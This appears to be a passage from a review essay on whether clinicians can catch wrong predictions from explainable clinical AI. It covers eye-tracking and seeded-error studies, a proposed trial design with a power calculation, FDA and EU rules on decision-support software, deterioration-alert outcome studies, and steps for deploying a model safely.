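*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where doctors looked during the same experiment, based on the 19 of the 38 doctors with usable eye-tracking data. The screen showed four explanations at once: a comparison of the advised dose with alternatives, the predicted change in the risk of death, the five most important features, and the three training examples that had most influenced the AI's learning. Doctors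 looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 fixations on average, against 704), but nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew 94 fixations on average with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, and the study had too few doctors to tell whether that difference was real.

The doctors looked back at the monitor or the chart no more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They had just examined both, so they may have had no need to. A doctor can also reject an extreme dose from memory. But to find a false value in a summary, a doctor has to go back to the readings. A link on the screen makes that quicker, but this experiment suggests that designers can't count on doctors to use it when something seems wrong.

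Expertise seems to matter, although the studies are hard to compare. The dermatologists mentioned earlier usually rejected incorrect advice when their own first answer was right, but Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with incorrect advice on a skin problem. They also cite a study of psychiatric prescribing in which explanations did not help clinicians resist intentionally poor recommendations.

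### When the explanation is wrong

An explanation can mislead even when the advice is sound. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients. Their doses differed from a specialist panel's by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 units when they saw the AI's dose, and 0.89 units when they also saw how much each feature contributed to it. Only the junior clinicians improved significantly, but both junior and senior clinicians became more confident.

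In another ten cases, the researchers shuffled the contributions so that they were matched to the wrong features, without telling the clinicians. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, and junior clinicians were the most affected. If the clinicians had recognised the explanations as nonsense and ignored them, they should have done about as well as with the dose alone. However, the benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the drop may reflect lower confidence, which would have been a sensible reaction.

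Many studies show clinicians only correct advice, so they can't test whether clinicians catch wrong predictions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only correct advice to keep the study short, and acknowledges that wrong advice could impair performance. The bacteraemia simulation also used only accurate predictions.

The experiments that did include a wrong prediction or explanation differ in what they showed people.

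| Experiment | Explanation | Data that every participant could see |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour's trial | Heat map of a chest X-ray | The X-ray, symptoms, examination and laboratory results |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | The model's formula | All eight facts about the apartment |
| Festor and colleagues | Four explanations of a recommended dose | Monitor, chart and mannequin |
| He and colleagues | Feature contributions, some shuffled | The patient's records |

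None of these experiments compared summaries alone with summaries linked to their readings. Every participant had access to the underlying data, and the researchers varied the advice or the explanation. Brown and colleagues, whose study of 39 clinicians measured self-reported trust, note that the most similar earlier studies of clinicians did not use repeated measurements. Other studies may have made the comparison, but a hospital can't learn from these experiments whether linked readings help its doctors catch errors.

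### Visible errors and unforeseeable outcomes

A prediction can turn out wrong even when nobody made a mistake. Some children with a well-founded low risk estimate will still have a complication, and their records may contain nothing that sets them apart. A study that scores doctors against outcomes counts these cases as failures, along with errors that a careful reader could have caught.

Clinicians' predictions can also become more accurate without the clinicians checking the model. *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that used heart tracings and 801 other features. When clinicians saw its output, the Youden index of their predictions rose by 12% on average. But the model alone did better than the clinicians, so they could have improved by copying it. The increase therefore doesn't show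 that they could recognise its wrong predictions.

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether clinicians catch wrong predictions. The paper's AI agent chooses which of a patient's records to read and then estimates the risk of death. Three ICU clinicians, all co-authors, assessed 72 of the agent's cases. The team had chosen these cases so that wrong predictions were common. The agent was wrong about survival to 90 days in 33 of them (46%), compared with 26% in the full data.

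The clinicians first made their own predictions without seeing the agent's. They had every record available eight hours after the patient arrived, a median of 124 per case. In 20 of the 33 cases the agent got wrong, at least two of the three clinicians were also wrong. They then reviewed the agent's work, still without knowing what had happened to the patient, and rated its prediction as at least defensible in 182 of 216 reviews.

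Three clinicians each reviewed the agent's 33 wrong predictions, for a total of 99 reviews. Only 34 reviews across all predictions, right or wrong, gave a rating below "defensible", so the clinicians must have accepted the wrong prediction as defensible in at least 65 of the 99.

This could mean that the clinicians were poor at spotting errors, or that the first eight hours of records did not contain enough information to reveal them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a clinician's agreement with a prediction is weak evidence that it is right when both are based on the same records.

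Some of the agent's other errors were visible. It was confident but wrong about four of 546 emergency patients, and the researchers traced each error to a single imaging report. One of these patients had pancreatitis, but an ultrasound report had suggested an inflamed gallbladder, and the agent had not ordered the blood test for pancreatic enzymes. A doctor on a ward could have noticed the missing test, but would have had to do so without knowing the right diagnosis, which the researchers knew when they looked for the cause.

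| What went wrong | Can a clinician find it in the data? |
|---|---|
| A false reading changed a feature | Often, if the trace is available and the fault has a recognisable shape |
| The software used the wrong window | Yes, if the screen gives the start and end times |
| The software filled a gap with a typical value | Yes, if the screen marks it or the chart contains the real value |
| The model misjudged an unusual patient | Sometimes, with medical knowledge |
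| Something new happened after the prediction | No |

A fair test of a display should use errors from the first three rows, because researchers can insert them deliberately and know the right answer. Bao's study contained such an error by accident when a formatting fault in eight cases removed the numbers from 11 laboratory results before they reached the agent. The clinicians' screen showed the true values and marked them, so the study didn't test whether clinicians would have noticed the fault unaided.

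### A trial of linked readings

The missing comparison would randomly assign clinicians to one of two displays of the same model. Both displays would show the predicted risk and the features, with their contributions and reference ranges. One would also link each feature to its readings, formula and time window. Both groups should be able to open the ordinary patient record separately. Otherwise, the group without links would have no way to find a false reading, which would give the links an unfair advantage. The participants should include nurses and junior doctors, but nobody who helped build the display.

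The cases would come from past patients whose readings specialists had checked. Each case would have a clean version and a version with a deliberate error large enough to move the predicted risk across the hospital's threshold for action. The clean version would provide the right answer, so the child's later outcome wouldn't matter. For each case, some clinicians would see the clean version and others the altered one.

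| Seeded error | Example | What the linked display would show |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact | A false heart rate of 135 at the end of the window | A jump in the trace |
| Wrong window | A "trend during surgery" that covers only the hours on bypass | The actual start and end times |
| Imputed value | A typical blood pressure, although the chart contains a low one | An empty list of readings |

Some errors should raise the predicted risk and others lower it, to show whether clinicians miss more of the falsely reassuring scores. The linked display should not carry a warning about the error, or the trial would test the warning instead. Given the apartment results, a third group that sees warnings would be worth adding if the researchers can recruit enough people.

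Each clinician could judge 18 cases, of which six contain a seeded error (two of each type) and 12 are correct controls. Four of the controls should contain odd but genuine readings, such as a real arrhythmia that also shows in the blood pressure. Otherwise, someone could score perfectly by rejecting every case with a strange trace. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes an earlier trial that gave physicians 16 written cases, with an AI's list of diagnoses that included the right one in exactly half of them. The error rate proposed here, one third, is closer to ordinary use but still high. People who meet many errors may start to search for them, so the proposed trial would probably overestimate how many errors clinicians catch at work.

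In nine cases, clinicians would study the records and write down their own estimate before seeing the prediction. In the other nine, they would see the prediction first. Each set of nine would include one error of each type, and the researchers would randomise which set came first. The researchers could also calculate the weight of advice from the cases in which clinicians gave their own estimate first.

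The test should have a time limit because clinicians have limited time at work. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* reports that the trial with 16 written cases allowed two minutes for each. Bao's clinicians took a median of 3.4 minutes to make a prediction and 1.2 minutes to review the agent's. A limit of three minutes per case would keep the whole session under an hour. After the limit, clinicians could continue for as long as they liked on two cases, one with a wrong prediction and one with a correct prediction, and revise their answers. If they found the error only with extra time, the hospital would know that lack of time was the obstacle.

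For each case, the clinician would accept the prediction, reject it or ask for a second opinion, and say what was wrong. The main outcome would be the share of seeded errors that clinicians caught by identifying the faulty feature or reading and not accepting the prediction. The researchers would also report how often clinicians rejected correct predictions, and d′, which combines the two rates. They should record whether each clinician opened the trace, because a doctor who never looked needs a different remedy from one who looked and missed the artefact, as the Utrecht reviewer often did. They can collect trust ratings at the end to see whether the ratings predict any of these results.

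### How many clinicians the trial needs

Suppose clinicians catch 40% of the seeded errors with summaries alone (p₁) and the researchers want to detect a rise to 60% with linked readings (p₂). For 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent judgements of wrong predictions in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

This gives 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 94 judgements in each group. Six judgements by one clinician are not independent, because someone who is careful once tends to be careful every time. The usual correction multiplies the number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per clinician and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 6 and a guess of 0.2 for ρ, this doubles the number to about 188. Dividing by six and rounding up gives 32 clinicians in each group.

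| Errors caught with summaries alone | Errors caught with linked readings | Clinicians needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 28 |
| 40% | 60% | 64 |
| 40% | 50% | 258 |

Both the 40% and the 0.2 are guesses, so the researchers should run a small pilot first. They should also draw the errors from a larger pool instead of giving everyone the same six, since the result might otherwise depend on how easy those six were to spot. The analysis would then need to allow for differences between cases as well as between clinicians.

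A trial of 64 clinicians would measure false rejections less precisely. If each group rejected about 25% of the correct predictions, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 11 percentage points, which is uncomfortably wide. If linked readings raised the share of errors caught from 40% to 60% but also raised false rejections from 25% to 43%, d′ would hardly change, because the doctors would have become more suspicious but hardly better at telling wrong predictions from correct ones.

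Festor's team recruited 38 doctors for a simulation at one site, while Nagendran's computer-based study recruited 86. A computer-based trial across several hospitals is therefore the more realistic way to recruit 64 clinicians who care for children after heart surgery.

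## Deciding what bedside checking can be relied on for in use

A trial with seeded errors would measure how often a hospital's clinicians catch bad predictions, but the hospital would still have to decide which errors to rely on clinicians to catch and which to look for in some other way. United States law already addresses part of this question, since some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations themselves.

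### The American rule

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US. The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, took certain decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. The agency sets out its reading of that exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that isn't binding but tells developers what to expect. To be exempt, software must meet all four of these criteria:

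1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional's decision without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

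The fourth criterion gives legal weight to whether doctors can check a prediction, but a model like the Zhejiang hospital's would fail the first criterion because it analyses a pattern of measurements. FDA counts "multiple, sequential, or repeated measurements" from a monitor as a pattern. Hourly heart rates and oxygen saturations qualify, even if the software takes them from the patient's record, and so does a day's series of blood tests for heart damage. A single blood pressure of 120/80 is medical information, and routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters generally don't form a pattern. FDA acknowledges a continuum between one sample and continuous sampling. Readings taken every five minutes during surgery are well towards the continuous end.

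Feeding the model a mean or a slope would hardly change this, since software that computes a slope is analysing the repeated measurements. A company selling such a model in the US therefore couldn't avoid device regulation by linking every feature to its readings, however good the links were. (The Zhejiang hospital is in China, so FDA has no say over its own models.)

FDA holds that software intended for critical, time-sensitive decisions also fails the fourth criterion, because a professional making such a decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The agency is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, which it says increases when people must act urgently.

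FDA used to raise this objection under the third criterion. On 6 January 2026 it moved the objection to the fourth but, as the National Law Review noticed, left at least one mention under the third. It published a corrected version of the guidance on 29 January. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, concludes that the agency's overall approach to time-critical software is unchanged and that it still hasn't explained which decisions are time-critical.

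Two of FDA's examples fall on either side of a postoperative risk model.

| | Risk after lung transplantation | Risk of death in hospital | A model like Zhejiang's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Death and complications within 90 days and one year | Death during the operation or the hospital stay | Complications after heart surgery |
| Inputs | The patient's clinical characteristics and published evidence | Near real-time physiological measurements | Age, diagnosis, laboratory results and readings from surgery |
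| Use | Planning before the transplant | Immediate escalation of care | Closer watching or earlier treatment |
| FDA's position | It does not intend to enforce the device rules | A device under FDA oversight | Probably a device, because of the readings |

These two examples differ in their inputs, their purpose and how far ahead they predict, so they don't show which difference determines how FDA treats them. Another pair is more informative because only the timing differs. FDA does not intend to regulate software that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the same software is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Low cardiac output usually appears within a day of heart surgery, so a model that predicted it might count as a device because of timing alone, even if it used no monitor readings.

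The guidance is still useful to designers of regulated displays because it describes what a reviewable recommendation needs. The software or its labelling should identify the inputs, explain in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, and describe the data they used. For each patient, the output should flag "missing, corrupted, or unexpected" input values. FDA also wants recommendations to rest on "data points whose meaning is well understood by the intended user". The trend of systolic pressure did not meet that standard for the Zhejiang doctors. To avoid information overload, the agency suggests putting the facts that matter most to the decision first and making further detail available.

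The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion, but it does not set a minimum share of errors that users must catch. A display could therefore meet the criterion by giving doctors the right information, even if they seldom catch errors.

### The European rules

The EU asks for human oversight in addition to regulation, so being easy to review doesn't exempt software from the rules. Under the AI Act of 2024, an AI medical device is "high-risk" if the device rules require an outside body to assess it. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, this covers the vast majority of such devices, including decision-support software. Makers of high-risk devices must comply with both the AI Act and the older device regulation.

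Three articles of the Act are relevant to checking. Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the hospital, as the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system in use, and to suspend it if the hospital has reason to think it presents a risk.

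None of these duties applies yet to AI in medical devices. They were due on 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 August 2028. It also reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by that update, so developers have no agreed standard for how much oversight is enough. The duties may change again before they apply, because the European Commission has proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI.

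### Examining each prediction, or trusting the results

American law lets a clinician's review replace a regulator's when the clinician has time for it. Some researchers doubt that such a review is worth much. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current explanation methods can't reassure a clinician that a particular prediction is right. Clinicians have to guess why a model relied on part of an X-ray, and may assume too readily that the reason was sound. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended thorough validation instead, and saw explanations mainly as a tool for developers and auditors. Rudin (2019) also distrusted such explanations, but concluded that developers should use models people can understand directly when the stakes are high.

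This criticism is strong against contributions and heat maps, but it doesn't apply to the original readings. A doctor who finds a false heart rate of 135 at the end of patient B's trace has found an error in the model's input, even without knowing how the model used it.

Validation also cannot protect an individual patient from a bad input. Suppose false readings spoil 2 of every 100 predictions. If the developers validate the model on records with the same faults, those two errors are averaged with the other 98 results, and the model may pass comfortably even though the next child with a loose sensor will get a wrong estimate.

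The case against relying on doctors is that they also reject good predictions. Let w be the share of predictions that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that clinicians reject, and r the share of right ones that they reject. If rejecting a wrong prediction avoids harm B on average, and rejecting a right one causes harm C, checking does more good than harm when

w × c × B > (1 − w) × r × C

With the rates from Festor's simulation (c = 83%, r = 29%) and a model that is wrong 10% of the time, B would have to be at least 3.1 times C for checking to be worthwhile. If the errors were subtler than Festor's extreme doses and clinicians caught only 40% of them, with r unchanged, B would have to be at least 6.5 times C.

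The ratio of B to C depends on whether the score is high or low. Rejecting a falsely low score may save a child whom nobody was watching, while rejecting a correct one leads to some extra monitoring. Rejecting a falsely high score saves some work, but rejecting a correct one can leave a sick child without help. Doctors therefore have most to gain from checking reassuring scores, which they have least reason to open. A high score warrants a prompt response unless the check finds a definite fault, such as a detached sensor.

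This arithmetic applies when the response to a high score is harmless, such as a visit or closer observation. If the response is another operation or a drug with serious side effects, acting on a false alarm can do great harm, so the doctor should check the readings first.

### Alerts that did not wait for anyone to check them

A large American study looked at hospitals that acted on high risk scores without asking anyone to examine the scores first. The Epic Deterioration Index is a risk score built into Epic's electronic health record software. Eleven hospitals in New Jersey used it to call rapid response teams, the critical care staff who go to patients getting worse elsewhere in the hospital. Nahass, Hanna and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in July 2026.

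In the system described in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026), software recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes from 31 variables, including vital-sign trends, laboratory results and nursing assessments. When a score reached the red band, at about 60, the software sent a notification straight to the rapid response team's phones. It withheld the alert if the patient was already receiving intensive or comfort care, or had set off a rapid response or sepsis alert in the previous six hours.

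The study covered 23,132 high-risk adults. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), the organisation that runs the hospitals, reports these results:

| High-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Had a rapid response team activation | 25.3% | 37.5% |

Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The odds of death fell by 24% before adjustment for the patients' risk and by 18% after it, so roughly a quarter of the apparent improvement came from differences between the earlier and later patients.

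Since the study compared patients before and after the change, anything else that improved between the two periods could have contributed. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notifications. The definition of "high-risk" is another weakness. If it depended on reaching the red band, and nurses began to take readings more often, more patients would have reached the band briefly, and the later group would have contained milder cases. Adjustment may have corrected for only part of this.

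Two other studies had designs better suited to showing cause and effect. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) examined alerts from the same Epic index for 9,938 patients on four general medical units at one hospital. The researchers compared patients whose scores fell just above and just below the alert threshold. These patients are much alike, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert. The alerts, which prompted nurses and doctors to work through a plan together, were associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in a combined outcome of rapid response, transfer to intensive care and cardiac or respiratory arrest. The researchers counted rapid response calls as a bad outcome, whereas the New Jersey hospitals were trying to increase them.

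A model can save lives even if it is hard to check at the bedside. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a randomised trial of a different system, covering about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units. In units that used the system, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. Its input was nursing documentation, and its researchers modelled it on how nurses keep watch over patients. A doctor can't verify that kind of information from a trace.

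These results strongly support measuring outcomes. They don't show that checking is useless, because none of the studies compared immediate alerts with alerts that a clinician had first checked against the readings. The New Jersey team did check, but by assessing the patient at the bedside before deciding what to do. Southwick (2026), in *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*, quotes Andy Anderson, one of the study's authors, as saying that the doctor and nurse make the ultimate decision. If a loose sensor had caused the alert, the team would have lost a few minutes and probably found the sensor.

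A team can't do the same for a prediction that a child will have an infection in five days, because the child may look well today. The alert studies therefore support acting first when illness would already be visible at the bedside and a visit does little harm, but they provide much less evidence about predictions like the Zhejiang ones.

The New Jersey hospitals now plan to look for patients whose scores are rising fast, even if they haven't reached the red band. This may give earlier warnings, but one false reading at the end of the window can easily distort a rate of change, as it did patient B's trend. Before calling a team, the software could wait for the next score, 15 minutes later, or recalculate the rise without any suspect readings.

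### Failures that no single patient reveals

A doctor who can see the vital-sign traces and the formulas used to summarise them can often catch a false reading, a wrong time window or a filled-in value. Other failures can't be seen in any single case, however carefully the doctor checks.

| Failure | What a doctor sees in one patient | What the hospital can see across many |
|---|---|---|
| Poor calibration (20% forecasts that come true 30% of the time) | A child who did or didn't fall ill | More complications than the forecasts add up to |
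| Drift (accuracy fades as patients, equipment or practice change) | An ordinary-looking prediction | Errors or unusual inputs that increase over time |
| Bias (the model does worse for one group) | One wrong prediction, if that | Different error rates by age, sex, ethnicity or diagnosis |
| Too many alerts | One needless interruption | The share of alerts that led to any action |

Even a new charting routine can cause drift, and models that learn from measurement patterns are especially vulnerable to it. Clinicians may miss bias even when the explanation points to it, as most did in Jabbour's trial.

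Even a whole hospital may need a long time to detect poor calibration. The Zhejiang records included only about 200 suitable heart operations a year. Suppose the model's forecasts for one year average 20%, which amounts to 40 children with complications. If the forecasts are accurate, the actual number will usually fall between 29 and 51. A count of 60 would be strong evidence that the model underestimates risk. In a group of 20 children, the same 50% excess would mean six complications instead of four, which often happens by chance.

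Calibration is even harder to check for rarer complications. At a rate of 6.7%, the hospital would expect about 13 children with arrhythmias a year, and a count of 20 could still be due to chance. A children's hospital that wants to check calibration for each type of complication, or for each ethnic group, will have to pool its results with other hospitals or wait several years.

The hospital can detect changes in the model's inputs much sooner. Two hundred operations a year is about four a week, and with 413 vital-sign data points per child, the hospital collects some 1,600 data points every week. If a software update doubled the share of missing values from 5% to 10%, the hospital could see the change within days, long before it affected enough children to show up in the outcomes.

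Successful treatment can also make an accurate prediction look wrong. Suppose the model correctly predicts that 30 of 100 children will develop a complication without early treatment, the staff treat them early, and only 20 do. The model now appears to overestimate the risk. If developers retrain it on these results without accounting for the treatment, it will underestimate the risk to similar children who are not treated early.

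### A procedure for putting a model into use

No study has established the best way to introduce a checkable model. The New Jersey hospitals took several of the precautions below, but nobody tested which ones mattered. In NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *Dr. Suchi Saria on Building AI That Changes Care*, Saria, a researcher who runs a clinical AI company, treats good performance on past records as only a starting point.

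1. Validate the model on the hospital's own patients. Epic's index shows why a result from elsewhere isn't enough. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared it with five other warning scores at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system, where it did poorly. Yet Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic deterioration index falls short* notes that at Vanderbilt it predicted deterioration better than two simple scores. The studies may have differed in method as well as in patients, but a hospital about to use the index couldn't tell from them which result to expect. The validation should cover calibration, and error rates for each group of patients large enough to judge.

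2. Run the model silently. The software makes live predictions and stores them with their inputs, but clinicians don't see them. This exposes problems that past records hide. A laboratory result with a time stamp of 14:00 may not have reached the system until 15:30, so a model tested on the finished record had information that it won't have in practice. The hospital can find such gaps by recomputing each feature a few days later and comparing it with the stored one. The silent period also shows how many alerts to expect. At the flagship hospital in New Jersey, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, staff looked at how often the alerts fired and whether they fired for the right patients, then adjusted them because they were too sensitive. And because nobody has acted on the predictions, the outcomes give a clean baseline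 for judging calibration later.

3. Set alarms on the quality of the inputs. For one patient, the software should warn the clinician when a score depends heavily on suspect or estimated values, and give no score when too little of the window contains real readings. It should apply the same tests to low scores as to high ones. Across all patients, it should warn the technical staff when the share of missing, suspect or out-of-range values changes suddenly. A fault in a data feed can affect every child in the unit, and a bedside doctor would meet it only as a series of slightly odd cases.

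4. Log overrides and their reasons. A short menu is enough: false reading, wrong or outdated input, known explanation such as bypass, already treated, or medical disagreement. Someone then has to read the log. Ten overrides that blame the same type of sensor are a maintenance problem, while ten that cite medical disagreement about newborns may mean that the model is wrong for newborns. The log can't reveal errors that clinicians accepted, so each month a reviewer should also check the readings behind a random sample of accepted predictions. If overrides become rarer, that sample will help to show whether the model has improved or people have stopped looking.

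5. Review the misses. For each child who had a complication after a low score, a reviewer should look for a false reading, a missing value or a warning sign that the model ignored. Hindsight makes this treacherous, because nearly every record contains something that looks ominous once the outcome is known. A fairer method is to pair the child with one who had a similar score and recovered without trouble, and to hide from the reviewer which is which. If the reviewer finds as many warning signs in the second child, they probably don't explain the miss.

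6. Decide in advance when to switch the model off. The rule should name the person who can do it at any hour, and the events that require it, such as a replacement of the monitoring system, a data fault that nobody can correct the same day, or a complication count well outside the range that chance allows. Staff also need to know how they will choose which children to watch closely while the model is off. When the fault is fixed, the model should go back to running silently until its inputs and predictions have been checked again, because a repair to a data feed can change the meaning of a feature without changing its name.
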